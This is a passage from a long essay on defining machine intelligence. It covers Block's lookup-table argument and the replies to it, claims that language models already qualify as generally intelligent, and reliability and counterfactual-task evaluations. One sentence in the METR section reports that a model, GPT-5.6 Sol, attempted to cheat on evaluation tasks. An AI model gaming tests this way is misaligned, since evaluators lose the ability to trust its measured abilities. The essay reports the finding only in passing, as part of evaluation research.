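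A real conversation allows far more choices. Block assumed, arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour is long enough for 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible strings. If the team writes only one reply to each remark, the number of branches depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still 10^750.

Block replied that the size does not matter, because the neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also thought the machine might be physically possible in some part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible.

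#### Why the table seems unintelligent

Block denied that the fourth premise applies to every machine just because people design them all. He argued that if engineers build in general methods of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence belongs to the machine, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own despite the parents' efforts. But if the table makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and wrote it down.

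He compared the table to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. Both games are brilliant, but we cannot judge Jones's ability from them. Block took this to show that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. He did not think, however, that all intelligent beings must work in the same way. He thought it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

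Block's table is a serious problem for the demonstrated definition because it meets all three conditions. The smaller table of answers about the price of pens failed when the tester changed pens to pencils, but Block's has an entry for pencils and for every other change that a judge could type within the hour. It also succeeds every time the judge repeats the test, and anyone can check the transcript. People who agree that the table has no intelligence therefore can't use the three conditions to define intelligence, though they can still use them as a standard of evidence if no such table could exist.

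### Faulty behaviour

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami defends the definition. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He concludes that the example actually supports a form of behaviourism.

One likely fault is that the machine's words have no connection with its surroundings. It would say "It's snowing" just as readily on a hot day. Block considered a similar objection, that a table recorded last year could not discuss this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway could not either. He also extended the example to a robot. If the senses can distinguish only a finite number of stimuli in a given time, programmers could in principle store a response to every sequence of sights and sounds, and the robot would mention snow only when it saw some. A behaviourist can reject the typing machine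 because it lacks this connection, but would have to find another fault in the robot or accept that it is intelligent.

### Tables that cannot exist

Shieber defends the test as evidence of intelligence but not as a definition of it. He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that passing is overwhelming statistical evidence that the machine is not a lookup table. He compares the test to interactive proofs in computer science, in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking random questions and checking the answers.

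In the first part of the argument he infers a general capacity from a sample. If someone throws darts at random at a board and three-quarters of them land on red, the board is probably mostly red, and more darts make the conclusion safer. Shieber supposes that a system has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge picks k sequences at random, and the system passes if it handles three-quarters of them. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is then less than

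e^(−k/16)

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

In the second part, Shieber uses physics to rule out the table. A table that covers a fixed share of all possible conversations has to grow exponentially with their length. He estimates that the universe can store no more than 10^184 bits and rounds this up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible texts doubles with each character, and even a table of 10^200 bits would run out after about log2(10^200) ≈ 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would still be about 800 words. On the same assumptions, a table of 10^15 bits, which would fill about 125 one-terabyte disks, would run out after 50 characters, or about ten words.

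Block anticipated a definition that rules out such enormous tables. He thought anyone who adopted it had conceded his point, because a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the machine. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that behaviour can show whether a machine meets it. He claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument might show that the test is inadequate.

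The weakest part of Shieber's case is the assumption that judges choose their questions at random from everything anyone could say. Many actual judges ask about the same few subjects. Block suggested that a modest set of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and rambles. Shieber's figures do not rule out such a hybrid if the judge asks only what its designers expected. Shieber also warns that a transcript convinces only the person who asked the questions, because a reader cannot tell whether somebody arranged them in advance.

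### Memorising and knowing

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the difference between a table and a method into a formula:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify the system. Choi calls I the system's intelligence density.

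For example, a table of the 100 products of single-digit numbers takes about 700 bits, at 7 bits per entry. Dividing log2(100), which is about 6.6, by 700 gives a density of about 0.01. As the table grows, C increases in proportion to the number of entries while log N hardly rises, so the density falls toward zero. Long multiplication needs the same small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, or 800 bits in total. There are 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so log2 N ≈ 6.6n and the density is 6.6n/800. This is about 0.02 for two-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with n. Choi defines a system as knowing a domain if its output can grow without limit while its description stays the same length, and as memorising if the description has to grow along with the number of outputs.

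A table of all hundred-word conversations in a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a density of about 10^−400 and counts as memorisation. Choi places electronic adding circuits in between. An ordinary adder needs more components to handle longer numbers, so its density stays constant, and Choi says it computes sums without knowing addition. An adder and a program may therefore give identical answers for numbers up to some length and still be classified differently.

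Choi rejects the purely behavioural definition because C describes what is inside the system. But like Shieber, Choi thinks behaviour can reveal the difference. An examiner should choose a problem too large for the system to have memorised and check whether the system reaches the answer by short, regular steps. This supports a version of the test, and a new definition that Block could largely accept.

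Choi's definition requires us to imagine the domain growing without limit. Block similarly discussed the idea that people could in principle carry on a conversation for ever and a lookup table could not. People die and their memories fill up, so to say what they could do "in principle" we need a theory of the mechanisms inside them. Growth is easy to define in arithmetic, where we can give the calculator more paper, but harder to define in conversation. Choi counts the words a language model produces, but the formula does not require them to be correct. Choi accepts that a truly random source technically meets the criterion, so correctness must be a separate requirement.

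#### The Chinese room

In a 1980 example about understanding, the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and receive answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese, whereas defenders of the "systems reply" say that the room as a whole does. Unlike Block, who objected only to very simple processing, Searle meant his argument to apply to any program that works by manipulating symbols. Choi points out that a finite rulebook could not list the answer to every possible sum, so a book that could handle them all would have to contain a method of calculation. Because the room solves new problems, someone could therefore credit it with intelligence, which is all the demonstrated definition covers, and still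 agree with Searle that it understands nothing.

### The case that language models already qualify

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level general intelligence. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), uses inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best explain the evidence. We can't observe other people's intelligence directly, so we infer it because it explains what they say and do. Chen and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should apply to machines. They conclude that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

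They do not rely on any single test. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold medals in academic olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

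Chen and colleagues judged that the leading language models had met the first two. The researchers do not require the third for general intelligence, since few people meet it either.

#### The 2025 Turing test

Their evidence for the first tier includes a result from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant had five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama-3.1, given the same instruction, 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. For comparison, they picked GPT-4o 21 percent of the time and ELIZA 23 percent.

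Participants identified GPT-4.5 correctly only 27 percent of the time, so it easily passed the 70 percent mark in Turing's prediction. That mark is not very demanding, however, since ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close to it: participants identified it correctly 77 percent of the time. The test is also a poor measure of ability. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but fooled no more people. Seeming human apparently depends a good deal on manner, which the persona instruction was meant to change.

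Shieber's argument does allow the more limited conclusion that GPT-4.5 was not looking up whole conversations in Block's table. Choi puts the size of a large language model at about 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, and no model of that size could store 10^60 replies. GPT-4.5 could still have relied partly on memorised passages and conversational tricks.

#### Objections to the standard

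Several objections to Chen and colleagues amount to saying that language models lack something people have. The objections Chen and colleagues consider include that the models have no sense of self and that they "hallucinate", or state invented facts with confidence. According to Johnson, their general answer is that many qualities we associate with human thought are not essential to intelligence.

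To judge these failings fairly, we should ask whether we would call a person unintelligent for them. People confidently misremember events, and someone with severe amnesia may lose much of their sense of who they are but still reason well. It is therefore hard to treat either failing as proof that a system has no intelligence. The failings can still do harm. An intelligent lawyer would soon lose her clients if she invented court cases as often as some models have.

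Another objection to the tiers is that they provide only as much support as the tests in them. An olympiad medal is good evidence of general ability in a student because students who win medals can usually do a lot of other things. Someone has to show that the same is true of a machine. Adding tests from more fields helps if they can go wrong in different ways, since chance or a trick is then unlikely to explain success on all of them. But adding tiers doesn't remove a problem that affects every tier, such as the developers having trained the model on all the questions.

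Chen and colleagues can answer that we accept the same uncertainty about people. We do, but we know much more about which abilities tend to occur together in people than in machines.

### Does a known mechanism explain the behaviour away?

Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* published in response, objects to the inference to the best explanation. He thinks Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs. We get the concept of intelligence from the human mind, and we do not fully understand how the mind produces its behaviour. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already explains what the models do, so we need not add intelligence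 to the explanation.

The same disagreement arose in the 1970s. According to Shieber, James Moor proposed in 1976 that passing the Turing test should count as inductive evidence of intelligence. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a computational procedure would explain a machine's success better than intelligence would. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation. Shieber adds that it is hard to say which explanation is better without assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

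The two explanations may not compete, which is a difficulty for Stalker and Vannacci. A complete account of the neurons in a chess player's brain would explain every move she made, but her skill would still explain why she won. If a known mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, progress in neuroscience would gradually rule it out in people too. Vannacci could reply that people count as intelligent whatever neuroscientists discover, because they are the standard example. Block considered something similar when a critic asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his table. He thought he might have to call the table intelligent, because "intelligent" may refer to whatever human thinking turns out to be.

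A more serious difficulty is that "token prediction" describes the task developers trained a model to do, but very little about the mechanism. A model could predict the next token in "23 + 34 =" either by recalling the sum or by working it out. Both systems in the arithmetic example could therefore be token predictors, and Block would call only the table unintelligent. To apply his argument to a model, we would need to know the steps by which it produces its outputs, which Vannacci acknowledges are difficult to retrace.

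### The mimicry trap

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that its critics change the standard as soon as a machine meets it. Gilestro calls this the "mimicry trap", in which people treat a task as a sign of real intelligence until a machine can do it, and as mere imitation afterwards. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which had stood for thinking in general but seemed much less important to the debate after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has made the same complaint.

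The complaint has some force, but changing a standard can also be a reasonable response to evidence. People took chess as a sign of general intelligence because the only good players they knew were people, who could do many other things too. Deep Blue played better than any of them and could do almost nothing else. This showed that playing chess well doesn't require general ability, so it made sense to stop using the game as a test of it. The Turing test should be dropped as a test of general ability for a similar reason, now that GPT-4o has done no better at it than ELIZA.

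An objection is more suspicious when the critic cannot say what result would change their mind. Vannacci accepts that artificial general intelligence may be possible, but he asks for evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". No computer could meet this demand if it is taken literally, because a computer's mechanism produces everything it does. Block's standard is easier to meet, since a machine that solves new problems by general methods does not have the fault he found in the table.

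### The premises still in dispute

Most of the steps in Block's argument are no longer disputed. The number of one-hour conversations is certainly finite, Shieber grants that the machine is conceivable, and even Ben-Yami agrees that it isn't intelligent. The remaining dispute is about why it isn't, which matters for language models. If the machine fails because the replies in its table echo what people thought earlier, then a model trained on human writing has a similar problem. Block rejected that explanation in a footnote. He wrote that an identical machine that arose by accident, with nobody's thoughts to echo, would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. On his view, learning from other people's words does not disqualify a model.

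Block said little about how complex the processing has to be. He asked for a certain "richness" but admitted that he could not say much about what it was. At the end of the paper he suggested that a computer might not be thinking even if it predicted exactly what a person would say by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. Shieber reports that Block later decided this suggestion went too far.

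The argument is therefore much less conclusive about existing machines than about the table, which nobody can build. It refutes the claim that the right behaviour is intelligence by definition, unless one is willing to call the table intelligent. It does not refute the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, which Shieber's calculations support so long as the judge's questions are hard to predict. Whether the evidence is good enough for language models depends on how much of their success comes from general methods and how much from stored material, and people who accept all of Block's premises can still disagree about that.

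## How consistent success has to be

The first condition for demonstrated intelligence is that success recurs, which rules out luck, but this condition does not specify how often a system has to succeed. Researchers have separate measures for whether a system succeeds once in many attempts, most of the time, or every time. They developed these measures largely to test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

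### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) credits it to Kulal and colleagues, who used it in 2019 for models that write programs. The measure suits programming because a programmer can run tests on all k programs and keep one that passes.

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where a company cannot attempt a refund several times and keep the best result. In the test, a language model handles requests to a shop or an airline, and a second model plays the customer.

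Researchers average both measures over all the tasks in a benchmark. When k is 1, both are simply the average success rate. If a system succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, 10 runs form 45 possible pairs. If a system succeeds in 8 of the 10 runs, both runs succeed in 28 of the pairs and both fail in one, so pass^2 is 28/45, or 62 percent, and pass@2 is 44/45, or 98 percent.

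Many evaluations provide too little data for either calculation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only the average success rate, often from a single run.

### Two ways to average 80 percent

Suppose two systems, Slip and Gap, both succeed 80 percent of the time. Slip has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, while Gap always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails the rest.

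| | Slip | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in 8 tries (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 80% |
| Success in all 8 tries (pass^8) | 17% | 80% |

Slip's pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that an agent's repeated runs often are not. Gap scores 80 percent on every measure because repeating a task never changes its result.

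Slip can do every task on the test but makes mistakes. Its owner can correct many of them by asking each question five times and taking the most common answer, since at least three of the five attempts will be right 94 percent of the time. Gap does most tasks without mistakes but seems to lack whatever the fifth task requires, so repeating the question does not help. If the fifth task is always long division, the owner can give those questions to someone else. Both systems average 80 percent, so which is more intelligent depends on whether breadth or accuracy matters more.

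Real systems usually fall between the two. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of the shop tasks on average, with a pass^8 of about 25 percent. Its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2 percent, if it had resembled Slip, and 61 percent if it had resembled Gap. GPT-4o could therefore do some of the tasks dependably, but it could not be relied on to repeat many of its successes.

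### How many successes a claim of reliability needs

Eight successes in a row may look convincing, but Slip manages this about one time in six. If a system fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The highest failure rate still possible is the solution to

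(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which for large n is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system is at least 99 percent reliable, a tester needs about 300 successes without a failure, and 99.9 percent takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the first requirement to about 470 trials. After eight successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent.

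The trials also have to be independent and come from the range of tasks that the claim covers. Gap would pass 300 trials of a task it can do, which would be good evidence about that task but no evidence about the tasks it always fails.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply the rule in the other direction, to models that fail a reasoning problem 128 times in a row. The success rate is then probably below 3/128, or 2.3 percent, and they treat the model as unable to solve the problem. They count a model as capable if its success rate is at least one in eight. They chose this threshold to exclude lucky guesses, which works for a problem with a ten-digit answer but not for a true-or-false question, where guesses are right half the time.

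### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures success against the length of the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs an AI agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that predicted chance is 50% and 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

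The two horizons can be far apart. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A task had to be about eleven times shorter for the model's predicted chance of success to rise from 50% to 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a few months earlier, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates over a longer period.

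A 50% horizon does not show whether a model is more like Slip or Gap. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Recent models have become too good for METR to measure precisely. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the model had nearly exhausted the set of tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. In June, METR (2026) found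 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

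#### Is half the time good enough?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to the 50 percent bar. He thinks it is "weird" to rate each system by the length of problem it gets right half the time. Few employers would say that an accountant could do tax returns if half of them were wrong. People who hear that a model "can do" five-hour tasks may assume that it usually succeeds.

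METR does not use a much higher bar because, it says, measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 2 percent of the tasks had a wrong answer key, a perfect system would score only 98 percent. The 50 percent bar is therefore a reasonable way to compare models and follow their progress. Even Witkin, who rejects the benchmark on other grounds in *Against the METR graph*, accepts that models improve at a similar rate when the bar is 80 percent.

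Marcus is still right that people can't use a 50% horizon to decide what work to hand over to a model. Naam estimates that on real tasks inside AI companies, models reach 80% success only on work that takes a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. These times are shorter than METR's partly because the required success rate is higher and partly because the tasks are messier.

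### Measuring the reliability of agents

The most detailed study of consistency in 2026 was Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests comprised 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

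The Princeton researchers ran every task five times. Where they could, they also set the models' "temperature" to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The results still varied, partly because of small rounding differences in the computers that run the models. For each task they calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Over many runs Slip would therefore score about 0.36 and Gap 1, despite their equal averages.

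Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was low in all the models, and that agents able to solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They combined consistency with measures of how well agents coped with changed conditions and how well they predicted their own success. Over 24 months, this combined score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so results might differ with other tasks or software.

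More recent models show a similar gap on some tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents multi-stage data analysis problems and required every decision to be correct. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54 percent of one group of 48 problems at least once in three attempts, but only 31 percent all three times. On another kind of problem, 11 of the 13 agents solved no problem all three times. GPT-6 Astra was steadier on a third kind, where it solved each problem either all three times or not at all.

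### What has to recur

People rarely need to solve the same problem twice, so success on similar problems is a more useful kind of consistency. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, treat a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar tasks. They consider a single question too noisy to reveal this pattern and a whole benchmark too mixed, so they group questions by the information a model has to use, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form of the answer. One group might contain word problems that take a single division to solve and have a whole number as the answer.

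The choice of which group of tasks to measure can substantially change the conclusion. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But when results were broken down by type of work, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single average would make them look moderately unreliable at everything.

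#### The mathematician with one theorem

Suppose a mathematician proves one great theorem and nothing else of importance. Her success has not recurred, so she gets no credit on a strict reading of the condition. That seems wrong, because nobody proves a great theorem by luck the way someone guesses a coin toss. If the proof has 200 steps and she had only a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, her chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a billion. In practice she would find and correct her mistakes, but that takes ability too.

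Her long proof therefore contains a good deal of repeated success. She may have failed for ten years before she found it, but this hardly matters, since other mathematicians can check the proof and ignore the failed attempts. Pass@k is a better measure of this kind of work than pass^k. But proving one theorem does not show that she could prove another as hard, since she may have chosen a problem that happened to suit a method she knew.

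#### The system that is always wrong

The model whose sums are always one too low would score 1 on the Princeton measure, but it fails the condition, which requires consistent success.

Consistent failure can be evidence of ability. If a system gets all of 100 true-or-false questions wrong, it almost certainly has information about the right answers, because the chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 2^100. Reversing its answers gives a perfect score, so on the demonstrated view, the system and the reversing step together can earn credit for success. Failure on open questions is harder to interpret because there are many ways to be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a model whose score on a set of reasoning problems fell by almost half after further training. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had left out the signal to stop. When they restored the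 signal, the score rose from 25 to 66.

### Intelligence or dependability

Some researchers treat consistency as separate from ability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures an agent's capability by its average success and its reliability by the share of tasks it solves in every run. People make the same distinction when they call a careless student brilliant, or a thermostat dependable but not intelligent. Rabanser and colleagues also consider reliability independent of raw capability. They accept that a perfectly accurate system would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

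The separation is less clear for long tasks, because a system that becomes more consistent on small steps may become able to finish a large task that it could not finish before. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it succeeds 17 percent of the time. They also trained models only on single steps and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Success on the longer problems tracked the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's horizon, likewise attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

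Intelligence requires consistency to the extent that a system needs it to do the task and an observer needs it to rule out luck. Neither purpose requires success every time. Slip's 80 percent would be ample if the questions were hard to guess and the tester had tried enough of them. A system can also succeed consistently without producing the same output each time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool is of little use if it always produces the same ideas.

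Any further consistency is a matter of dependability, which people need less of when someone can catch mistakes. In Rabanser and colleagues' example, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it works alone.

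## Testing whether success survives a change to the task

Suppose a teacher writes, "Tom is taller than Ann, and Ann is taller than Raj. Who is the tallest?" A child who compares the heights answers Tom, and so does a child who always picks the name that comes first. If every question follows this pattern, both children get full marks, however often they take the test.

The teacher can tell them apart by changing the question. "Ann is shorter than Tom, and Raj is shorter than Ann" describes the same heights in different words, so the answer should still be Tom, but the child who picks the first name now says Ann. If the teacher changes the heights as well, with "Tom is shorter than Ann, and Ann is shorter than Raj", the answer should change to Raj, but the same child says Tom.

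Counterfactual intervention requires a system to keep its answer when the facts stay the same (invariance) and to change it correctly when they differ (sensitivity). A system can be invariant without being sensitive, like a child who answers "Tom" to every question. A calculator that adds any two numbers correctly but fails if the user types an extra space has the opposite problem.

A change exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut no longer leads to the right answer. If the teacher replaces Tom with Sam, both children still answer correctly, because the name that comes first still belongs to the tallest person.

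### Seeing and doing

When a barometer falls, rain is likely, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a notation called the do-operator to mark this difference between seeing something happen and making it happen:

- P(rain | barometer low) is the chance of rain when someone sees a low reading.
- P(rain | do(barometer low)) is the chance of rain when someone forces the reading down.

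The "do" means that the experimenter sets the reading by hand, instead of letting the air pressure set it, and changes nothing else. The first probability is high, while the second is the usual chance of rain.

In the test of heights, the corresponding quantities are a child's chances of answering correctly when the tallest person happens to come first and when the teacher deliberately puts the tallest person later. The first is 100 percent for both children. The second is 100 percent for the child who compares heights and zero for the other. If the tallest person comes first in every question, the scores contain no information about the second quantity, however many questions there are.

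A less uniform test might include a few questions in which the tallest person comes later, and the teacher could compare scores on those questions with scores on the rest. But those questions might also be longer or use harder words, so the teacher could not be sure which difference mattered. Rewriting a single question so that only the tallest person's position changes avoids this problem.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

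Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 familiar tasks, changing the rules of each so that the general method stayed the same but the answers changed. They describe this informally as applying the do-operator to the conditions of a task. A model that had learned the method should do about as well under the new rules, while one that had learned only the usual answers should do worse.

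One task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine it is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, and we write 3 and carry 1. Other tasks involved a fictional programming language that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, and a chess game in which the knights and bishops swap starting positions.

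A model might fail simply because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each model an easier question that depended on the same rule, such as which number comes next in base nine. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest of their four models, when they asked it to reason step by step:

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | Easier check of the changed rule |
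|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base nine) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out what a program returns (lists start at 1) | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (pieces swapped) | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Drawing conclusions (premises contradict common sense) | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Completing a set in a card game (one rule reversed) | 100% | 61% | 96% |

On the chess task, GPT-4 scored hardly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, although it always gave the pieces' starting positions correctly. On most tasks the models still did better than chance under the changed rules. GPT-4's score in base nine rose from 39 percent with no worked examples in the prompt to 88 percent with sixteen. Models that did well under the usual rules generally did well under the new ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model,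 and that ordinary test scores are still useful.

#### Reworded problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They gave these tests to 25 models. Changing a name tests invariance, and changing a number tests sensitivity. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic would not be much harder.

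The models' scores varied from version to version. The best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 percentage points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile, but much of the variation could be luck. If a system has an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each will typically be about 18 points apart.

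The direction of the differences is better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was higher than the model's typical score on the new versions, which may mean that some of the originals were in the training data. GPT-4o's score barely fell. Changing the numbers generally lowered scores more than changing the names did.

Scores fell most, by up to 65 percent, when a remark was added that sounded relevant but was not. For example, a problem about the price of pens might mention that five of them are slightly shorter than the rest. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The result shows that an irrelevant change can make the models fail. But the explanation goes further than the evidence, because a pupil who has only ever seen problems in which every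 number matters might also try to use the five short pens.

#### The scrambled alphabet

A dispute over analogy problems shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way.

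In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and three GPT models similar problems with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models did badly, and found that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people.

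Both results can be right. Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models could not solve the changed problems unaided, and Webb and colleagues showed that something other than the analogy may have caused the failures. Whether the version with code should get credit for solving the problems depends on whether the code counts as part of the system, as it did for the model with a calculator.

### Competence-based evaluation

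The experiments of 2023 and 2024 tested models that companies have since replaced, and most compared average scores before and after a change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) test somewhat newer models and compare results on each question before and after the change. They use Chomsky's term "competence" to mean knowing a rule that applies to a whole family of problems, regardless of the problem's size or wording.

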